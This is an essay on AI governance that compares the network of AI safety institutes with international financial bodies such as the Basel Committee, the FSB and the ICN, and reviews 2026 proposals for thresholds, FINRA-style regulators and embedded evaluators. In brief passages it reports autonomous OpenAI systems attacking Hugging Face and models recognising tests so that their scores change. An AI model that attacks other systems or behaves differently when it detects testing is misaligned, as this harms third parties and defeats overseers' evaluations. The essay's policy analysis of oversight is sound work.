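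The FATF's assessments already rate results as well as laws, but its penalties would be harder to copy. Those penalties work mainly because foreign banks risk fines at home for handling criminal money. A company that buys AI from a badly rated developer usually runs no comparable legal risk, and Wagman does not explain who would shut that developer out of the market. The countries that matter most would be the hardest to punish, and the FATF has never listed the United States.

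### A binding rule for the most advanced models

In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, Daniel Stauffacher (2026) of the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva proposes dividing AI governance the way governments divided bank regulation in response to the 2008 crisis. He argues that they set common rules for the few globally important banks that could bring down the whole system, and that each country kept control of the rest of its banking regulation.

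A binding international agreement would cover loss of human control over advanced AI and its misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. It would apply to models that are much more capable than earlier ones and whose training exceeded a computing threshold set between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ would face the EU's stricter rules but not the international agreement. The agreement would treat American, Chinese, European and open models alike, which Stauffacher thinks would make it easier for rivals to negotiate.

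Countries would negotiate the agreement through the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and a UN scientific panel would review the threshold at fixed intervals. The institutes' network would work with the OECD and the UN's telecommunications agency to develop voluntary testing methods and formats for reporting incidents. Governments would decide everything else for themselves.

Stauffacher expects most countries to reject binding rules unless they also get access to the technology. He would offer them shared computing centres and help with adapting open models. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offered access to peaceful technology in exchange for limits on weapons, but he warns that many developing countries think they did not receive what they were promised.

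The financial precedent is weaker than Stauffacher suggests. The surcharge for important banks is soft law, which national supervisors impose under their own powers, so it does not show that governments will accept a binding agreement. Governments also did not leave the rest of banking to national discretion. The surcharge of 2011 was added to a Basel minimum that had applied to large international banks since 1988, whereas Stauffacher's agreement would have no existing rule to build on. He also concedes that a fixed threshold becomes a poorer guide as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing.

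### Safety buffers from Basel III

Pranav Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) copies the financial rules in the most detail. It deals with models that companies use internally, which are often more capable than the ones they sell and which few laws cover. Mehta argues that current safety policies examine one model at a time, much as supervisors before 2008 examined one bank at a time, and can miss a danger that builds up across the industry.

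Company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous abilities and security failures to a national coordinator. The coordinator would pass each report to specialists in, for example, cyberattacks or loss of control, who would have planned a response in advance. If the same jailbreak worked on two companies' models, the coordinator could see a pattern that neither company could. Mehta suggests that in the United States, the Commerce Department's export control bureau could receive the reports and the American AI institute could do the technical work. Britain's institute and the EU's AI Office would also be coordinators, and all would use a common reporting format.

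He then finds an AI counterpart for six parts of the post-crisis banking rules.

| Banking rule | AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| Capital requirements that rise with risk | More testing, audits and restrictions for riskier models |
| Surcharge for globally important banks | Stricter duties for companies whose failure would affect the whole industry |
| Extra buffer during a credit boom | Tighter controls while abilities are rising fast, looser ones when progress slows |
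| Public disclosure | Published figures on computing, test results and incidents |
| "Living wills", a bank's plans for its own closure | Plans for safely shutting down a dangerous model |
| Technical staff at central banks | Government specialists who can check companies' claims |

The counterpart of risk-weighted assets is a measure of how much damage a model could do if it went wrong:

effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach.

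Autonomy and reach are numbers between 0 and 1, set relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations that has an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5 would score 4 × 10²⁵. If the company cut its reach to 0.1 by connecting it to fewer systems, the score would fall to 8 × 10²⁴ and the company would face lighter requirements.

A second measure counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by their independence and access. Mehta's provisional weights for access are 1 for testers who can examine the model's internal workings and 0.2 for those who can only send it questions. If all the testers are equally independent, 300 hours with full access count for more than 1,000 hours of only sending questions. A third measure tracks how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. A low score on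 either of these measures would increase the requirements.

Mehta acknowledges that companies could game these numbers. A company that judged its own model's autonomy to be 0.4 instead of 0.8 would halve the first score, much as a bank can reduce its capital requirement with an optimistic estimate of defaults. His remedies resemble the Basel output floor. Companies would publish a score calculated from standard tables next to their own, and outside auditors could check both. But the Basel Committee could start from accounts that auditors already examined, whereas there is no agreed way to measure a model's autonomy.

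Mehta names other limits to the comparison. Lenders constantly judge banks and charge the weak ones more, but no market does this for the safety of AI companies. AI abilities can change within weeks, while credit booms last for years. If banks' buffers fail, a central bank can lend to them, but nothing similar can reverse the spread of a dangerous AI system. He concedes that critics could say his scheme imports "the appearance of rigour" and creates false confidence. He therefore wants to begin with a voluntary pilot and test the measures in exercises, such as a simulated theft of a model. Neither of the American agencies he chose can currently compel companies to report.

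### What the AI companies proposed

In May 2026 OpenAI backed a US-led international body that would include China. On 17 June the heads of several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, joined the G7's leaders for lunch at their summit in Evian, France. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told them that the world needed "a U.S.-led standards body" that would ideally cooperate closely with other democracies. The companies worried that each country would regulate them differently.

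*G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), a commentary for the Washington think tank Brookings, advised the G7 leaders to accept the offer with changes. It said that governments and civil society should help write the standards, and that the result must be enforceable, because otherwise it would be "only a suggestion, not a standard". It also recommended that the standards cover companies' market behaviour, such as whether they give rivals fair access to computing power.

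The commentary cites the FATF's standards and Basel III as standards that were not voluntary in practice. The Basel rules are compulsory for a bank whose national regulator has adopted them, but much less so for countries. The EU, for example, kept its exemption for derivatives after the Basel Committee gave it the lowest grade. To make AI standards enforceable in the same way, G7 members would first need national regulators with power over developers, which most lack.

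OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, suggested a different source of pressure in the Financial Times on 1 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he proposed a forum of government representatives, independent experts and others that would set standards and analyse risks. Countries and companies that followed its rules would get access to the technology. Similarly, host supervisors could shut out badly supervised banks after BCCI. The United States showed in June that it can withhold models, when it barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's best ones.

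But the threat of losing access works only while those outside the forum have no good alternative. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled more expensive systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. The country that controlled access could also ignore the forum's rules without losing access itself.

Hassabis published a fuller plan on 14 July. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Members' fees fund FINRA, and the SEC oversees it. Under his plan, a board of independent technical experts would run the new body, AI companies would fund it, and the federal government would supervise it.

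Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes how the body would work. It would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, and companies would give it these models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them, with help from federal agencies and national laboratories, for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and then work with the companies to fix any problems. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), taking part would be voluntary at first, and Hassabis hoped the body would be operating by the end of the year.

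Hassabis's body would differ from FINRA mainly in starting as voluntary, so a developer that disliked a test result could leave. American law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel its members. FINRA is also a national organization with no foreign regulators among its members. The plan would therefore give other countries no vote on the American standards it produced, though they could copy them, as Simmons thought they copied the rules of dominant financial centres.

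### Washington's response

Lawfare traces the FINRA idea to a proposal one of its contributors made in April, which Google took up in June. The idea then moved quickly because companies were unhappy with the government's improvised interventions. The June restrictions had led Anthropic to switch off two models temporarily, and OpenAI had made significant changes to a model at officials' request.

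Within days of Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Claims Journal's reprint of the report, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), says the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had praised Hassabis's proposal. It was unclear who would pay for the government's version, what tests it would require, or why a securities regulator should oversee companies that had not yet sold shares to the public.

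By late August the administration had circulated a draft order to create such a body, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the order had gone no further. In mid-September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (Steele, 2026) argues that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Lall's account of Basel II lends support to this view, since large banks gained influence there without funding or running the Committee. Hassabis's body, by contrast, would depend on AI companies for its budget.

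Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, worried more about political control. A Supreme Court decision in June had left every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House, so a new AI regulator would be too. He preferred to copy the accounting standard setter that IOSCO had worked with. For its first quarter century, he wrote, it was a club of accountancy bodies. In 2001, under pressure from the SEC, it became a board of full-time members who gave up their ties to firms and drew their salaries from a separate foundation. In 2009 securities regulators gained a veto over appointments, but not over the board's standards, which more than 140 jurisdictions now require.

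Gadinis wants a similar board to write requirements for leading AI companies, and independent auditors to check compliance. The accounting board reformed because companies could use its standards to raise money abroad only if regulators accepted them. An AI board would need some authority to make its standards equally necessary, so the proposal would still depend on the government regulators Gadinis distrusts.

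In October Trump instead announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported that Bessent and Vice President JD Vance would also belong to it. The force has since told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Gadinis's proposal also includes auditors, but they would check compliance with a common standard, which nobody has written yet.

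Hashim and colleagues also describe three bills in Congress that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Two would leave the testing to independent organizations. The third, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If one of the bills passed, the United States would have a regulator able to put international AI standards into force, as its bank regulators do with Basel standards.

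### The Financial Stability Board's own work on AI

The FSB itself took up frontier AI in 2026. Its chair raised the subject in letters in August and October, and the FSB worked on sound practices for financial firms. Working through the FSB requires no new institution, because it already has members, staff and a way to monitor what members do.

The FSB's charter limits it to weaknesses in the financial system, however, and its members have power over financial firms, not AI developers. If a new model were unusually good at finding flaws in banking software, supervisors could tell banks to repair the flaws quickly or prepare for a supplier's failure, but they could not make the developer delay or change the model. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon would be outside the FSB's mandate unless it also threatened financial stability.

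The US Treasury is a member of the FSB, and the Treasury secretary sits on the Super Intelligence Force. He can therefore take part in decisions about the AI models themselves, but in that role he acts for the American government and has no obligation to the FSB's other members.

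## Whether the AI safety institutes resemble the financial regulators' clubs

The table scores the financial bodies and the AI institutes' network on the six parts of formalization. The Basel Committee appears three times, for its first year, the year of the capital accord, and today.

| | Basel Committee, 1975 | Basel Committee, 1988 | Basel Committee, today | IOSCO, today | FSB, today | AI institutes' network, late 2026 |
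|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written mandate | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Permanent staff | Yes, from the BIS | Yes, from the BIS | Yes, from the BIS | Yes | Yes | No |
| Membership rules | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Legal personality | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Commitments by members | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Checks on members | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |

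After two years the AI network is slightly less formal than the Basel Committee was in its first, because the Committee could use the BIS's staff. By 1988 the Committee had added only one more formal feature, its members' promise to apply the 8% capital minimum. Its charter and peer reviews came about 25 years later, long after some 100 countries had adopted the accord. A low score for formality therefore does not rule out the AI network writing an influential standard. The accord spread mainly because supervisors had power over their own banks and foreign banks needed the American and British markets, so whether the AI institutes have similar advantages matters more than how formal their network is.

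### What the financial bodies had in common

The financial bodies all started with few members. Twelve countries formed the Basel Committee, eleven agencies from the Americas decided to open IOSCO to the world, and the G7 created the FSF. Financial crises led to the Basel Committee, the FSF and the FSB, but IOSCO grew without one, so a crisis is not essential.

The financial regulators' clubs also took a long time to produce strong standards. The Basel Committee took thirteen years from its first meeting to the accord. Nineteen years passed between IOSCO's meeting in Quito and its 2002 memorandum, and twelve between the FSF's first meeting and the FSB's first list of globally important banks. Each standard followed a shock: the debt crisis of the 1980s, the attacks of September 2001, and the crash of 2008. Powerful governments or regulators pushed for each standard.

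The AI network began without a crisis. The nearest thing to one came in 2026, when autonomous OpenAI systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the details shook the field. The heads of the leading AI companies responded by promising to let outside evaluators in, whereas the central bank governors had responded to Herstatt's failure by setting up a committee of supervisors.

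### Bank examiners and embedded evaluators

American law lets federal examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs without its consent and question its officers under oath. At the largest banks, examiners work on the premises all year. If they find a serious weakness, their agency can order the bank to correct it, and can fine the bank or remove its managers if it refuses.

AI companies have borrowed the idea of placing supervisors inside firms, but without the legal powers that bank supervisors have. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help examine how it trains its models. Amodei cited the supervisors who work inside banks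 as a precedent.

In October Anthropic gave this access to six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, and likened the arrangement to resident bank examiners. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reported that the six have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data and details of its models' architecture. METR can tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified.

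Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company made the arrangement because it wants to be accountable to the public but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, a wider right than the one it described in October. The report says METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to take those conclusions partly on trust, although METR was able to tell them that this evidence was missing.

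OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access" in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. It can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve each team member and any request for more access. Transluce does not consider its access comparable to an employee's. It accepts no payment and will give its full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

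Suppose an OpenAI engineer wants to tell Apollo's team that a monitoring system has missed something serious. If OpenAI has not approved the engineer in advance, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with the engineer. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that then bar Apollo from publishing what it learned unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. A bank examiner who heard something similar from a trader could demand the records and question the trader's manager.

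OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly meets the accord's pledge but falls short of Altman's.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with bank supervision because Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot opt out of supervision. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, because some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and it accepts free use of those companies' models. METR is also far smaller than Anthropic, with about 35 employees. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The money may solve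 the problem of size, but it will not give METR a right to keep its access.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organizations have proposed stricter terms in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, protection from retaliation, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. OpenAI's pilot with Transluce provides much less access than the letter calls for. The signatories also want such conditions codified and enforced, which would require someone with authority over the companies.

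Unlike bank examiners, whose reports are normally confidential, embedded evaluators such as METR and Transluce can publish theirs. But they can only hope that publicity will influence the company or its customers, whereas a bank supervisor can act on what its examiners find.

A right of entry does not guarantee strict supervision either. Herstatt's supervisors had legal powers but relied on auditors who believed the bank's management. In October 2026 the top Democrat on the US Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to formally criticize banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

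The difference in access also limits what governments can do together. Under the Concordat, a host supervisor that worried about a foreign bank could ask the home supervisor, which had the power to find out. The British AI institute can ask its American counterpart about a developer, but the American centre has no right to demand the answer from that developer. Both may end up with the same redacted version of METR's report.

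### Legal powers, ministers and money

Some of the Basel Committee's founders also had limited legal powers. The Bank of England supervised banks largely by custom until the Banking Act of 1979 gave it formal licensing powers, and German supervisors had no firm legal basis for examining whole banking groups. This is the best reason to think the AI institutes could start without such powers and acquire them later. The Bank of England could rely on custom, though, because a bank that ignored it might one day need its help to borrow. An AI developer may value an institute's advice on biological weapons but can survive without it.

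The European Commission already has strong powers over developers, and an American regulator would gain similar powers if Congress passed one of the bills now before it. Two members with such powers could achieve a lot, as the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England did in 1987.

In 1975, some central banks were more independent of ministers than others. The Bundesbank was independent by law, while the British Treasury had the final say on interest rates until 1997. Supervising foreign branches was probably too technical to interest many ministers, so officials had more freedom to act. AI, by contrast, has interested heads of government from the start. Most of the AI safety institutes belong to a ministry, and the American centre has lost two directors this year and come under closer White House influence.

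Political attention can also help. The FSB obtained a charter within six months of the London summit because the G20's leaders wanted one. But such attention may push an institute towards secret work. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) summarizes an expert workshop on topics including how institutes should handle classified material and share information. An institute that works closely with its country's intelligence agencies may learn more about a model but be less able to share what it learns with foreign partners.

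The AI network has no host like the BIS, which pays for the Basel Committee's secretariat from its banking income. Before the network's members first met in 2024, *Safer together*, by researchers at the policy organization The Future Society, compared three ways to run a secretariat.

- **Rotation among members.** Countries would share influence over the agenda, but priorities could shift and experience could be lost at each handover.
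- **A permanent office in one country.** This would be more stable, but other members might suspect the host of favouring its own interests.
- **An existing organization such as the OECD.** It could offer legal immunity and a fair way to share costs, but it might be slow and pay less attention to the most advanced models.

Britain's role as coordinator for 2026 is closest to rotation. None of the three options would give the network a host with an income like the BIS's.

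American and British support for the Committee lasted through several changes of government before 1988. Britain has supported the AI network consistently so far, but the United States has renamed its centre twice and stopped publishing reports on particular models. The Committee carried on even though the United States delayed Basel II and has yet to finish Basel III, but by then it had been meeting for three decades and most countries already used its rules. A two-year-old network would find it much harder to manage without the country where most of the leading developers are based.

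### Capital ratios and test results

The Committee's members disagreed for years about what counted as capital before they negotiated a comparable ratio, and Basel II later made it less comparable. This history suggests that evaluators could make AI tests comparable in the same way, by agreeing on settings, scoring methods and the number of attempts. The network's July 2026 guidance is a start. According to Fort, NIST had already listed shared testing practices in 2024 among the subjects ready for standards, while techniques for explaining how models work needed more basic research.

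But the Committee was negotiating over amounts of money in audited accounts, which do not depend on how an examiner words a question. AI test results are less settled, because a model's score may rise when an evaluator improves the prompt or fall when the model recognizes the test. Better access does not remove this difficulty. METR had access to Anthropic's internal evidence, but found that much of what the company later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure what it meant.

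Supervisors also knew that more capital made a bank safer, because the bank could absorb larger losses. An AI model that scores high on a hacking test could be dangerous to release, but it could also help companies find and repair flaws in their own software. How dangerous it is depends on who can use it and how well its safeguards work, so regulators cannot simply set a minimum or maximum score the way the Committee set 8%.

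A more modest goal would be for members to accept each other's tests, which *Safer together* suggested so that developers would not have to repeat them in every country. Host supervisors similarly rely on a home supervisor's examination of a banking group. Accepting tests could work without a common safety threshold, since a government could accept another's measurements and still draw its own conclusion about the risk. It would first need to trust the other institute's methods, and the network's joint tests may help build that trust.

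### Markets, companies and China

In 1987 Japanese banks wanted to grow in New York and London, where supervisors could restrict their business. A software company can reach foreign customers without opening a branch, and once a developer has released a model for download, a regulator can hardly recall every copy. But regulators can still pressure companies that sell openly in their territory. The EU is the strongest candidate to use market access as leverage, as the Americans and British did, because it has the legal power and a large market that American developers want.

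The EU would mainly be a host regulator, though. In 1987 the United States and Britain controlled the largest foreign markets and supervised many of the banks that would have to follow the rule. If the EU imposed strict conditions today, most of the affected developers would be American, and their own government might take their side. Developers could also delay a product in Europe while selling it elsewhere. The EU can make rules for its own market without the United States, but it would struggle to make them a common standard.

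What the companies want is a closer parallel. American banks accepted higher capital requirements more readily if foreign rivals would face them too. Amodei similarly argues that commercial competition can set off a "race to the bottom", and he wants all the leading developers to slow down. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) went further and proposed principles for legislation.

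In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its head proposed to slow it. A common limit on speed could protect the leader's position. A rule can still be useful when its supporters are self-interested. American banks hoped the 1988 accord would burden their Japanese competitors, and bank capital still rose. But supervisors negotiated that accord after Congress had required them to set capital minimums, and no comparable law backs the developers' promises.

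Japan, the rival that worried American banks in the 1980s, belonged to the Basel Committee from the start. China is today's closest equivalent, because its developers compete with the leading American ones, but it does not belong to the AI institutes' network. An American company can therefore object that a strict standard would only help its Chinese competitors, much as American banks complained about foreign ones in 1986. The Committee's early success without China, which joined in 2009, twenty-one years after the accord, may not mean that the AI institutes could begin without it.

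The network has possible Chinese partners. Ziosi and colleagues say the Chinese AI Safety Network may play a role similar to an AI safety institute's, and *Safer together* recommended engaging with an AI cooperation centre linked to China and the other BRICS countries. American politics is a larger obstacle to Chinese membership than finding a counterpart. NIST has said it participates partly to counter authoritarian influence, so supporting Chinese membership would be awkward for it.

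### Thirteen years at Basel's pace

At the Basel Committee's pace, the AI institutes would agree on their first strong standard in 2037. That seems far too late for a technology whose abilities can change within months. Amodei thinks even companies' own safety work is too slow to keep up, which is his main reason for wanting to slow development.

But the thirteen years included a long stalemate. Once the United States and Britain had published their joint proposal, the other members took only eighteen months to agree on the accord. The FSB also shows that governments can reorganize an existing body within a few months of a crisis. A similar deal between two or three important members could speed up the AI network, provided they had enough control over the main developers to make the other members take notice.

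So far the network has been slower than the Committee was at the same stage. The Committee sent the Concordat to the governors in the autumn of 1975, less than a year after its first meeting. The AI institutes took twenty months to publish their first joint guidance. The Concordat also set out what home and host supervisors should each do, while the guidance assigns no tasks to the members.

Delay is also a bigger problem in AI. A bank loan worked much the same way in 1988 as in 1975, so supervisors could return to an old argument without starting again. AI tests go out of date quickly, and a rule written for chatbots may not cover the risks of agents. The institutes will probably have to agree on procedures that they can update quickly, such as who tests a model and when, and leave the tests themselves to specialists.

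### The International Competition Network

The financial bodies are a biased sample, because people study them for the influence they eventually had. Even among them, good conditions did not always bring results. The BIS hosted the FSF, the G7 supported it, and its members had power over banks, but it achieved little in ten years. IOSCO's members also had legal powers, but their talks on capital collapsed in 1992. An analogy based only on the 1988 accord would make success look more likely than it is.

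The International Competition Network (ICN) is a useful comparison because it has lasted without following the Basel Committee's path. Antitrust officials from fourteen jurisdictions founded it in October 2001, and it now has more than 130 member agencies. Members work through conferences, calls and working groups, and publish recommended practices that none of them is obliged to adopt. The ICN has no secretariat, so Canada's Competition Bureau does much of a secretariat's work, as Britain now does for the AI institutes.

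The ICN's members have plenty of legal power. Many can fine companies for fixing prices, and block mergers or ask a court to do so. The United States also supported the ICN, which it preferred to binding competition rules at the World Trade Organization. The founders' powers and American support were evidently not enough to turn the network into a body like the FSB.

The most convincing explanation is the ICN's task. A company planning an international merger may have to notify agencies in dozens of countries. The ICN recommends that a country require this only if the merger has a real connection to its market. If a French company buys a Brazilian one and neither sells anything in Kenya, the Kenyan agency saves itself work by staying out. Agencies can follow such advice without putting their own companies at a disadvantage, so there is little need for inspections or penalties. Verdier thought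 networks do well at this kind of coordination.

There are other possible reasons. Wrongly approving a merger can raise prices, but it rarely spreads trouble around the world as a bank failure can, so no crisis has forced leaders to strengthen the ICN. The OECD also has a competition committee with professional staff, which already reviews countries' policies. A single case is not enough to tell which of these reasons mattered.

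The ICN has also become somewhat more formal. In 2019 it introduced a framework on fair procedures, under which participating agencies commit to principles such as giving companies notice of the allegations against them. Each agency describes how its rules meet the principles, and other participants can ask to discuss concerns. This added a mild check on members without creating a central staff. The AI institutes could similarly promise to report their evaluation settings and methods in a common form.

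For now, the AI network's work resembles the ICN's more than the Basel Committee's. Agreeing to record a model's version or keep some test questions unseen takes little effort from each member and helps all of them. If the members instead set a common threshold for release, requiring companies to hold back any model above a certain level of hacking ability, the country whose developer reached that level first would bear most of the burden. It would be tempted to judge the test generously, just as a supervisor with a weak bank is.
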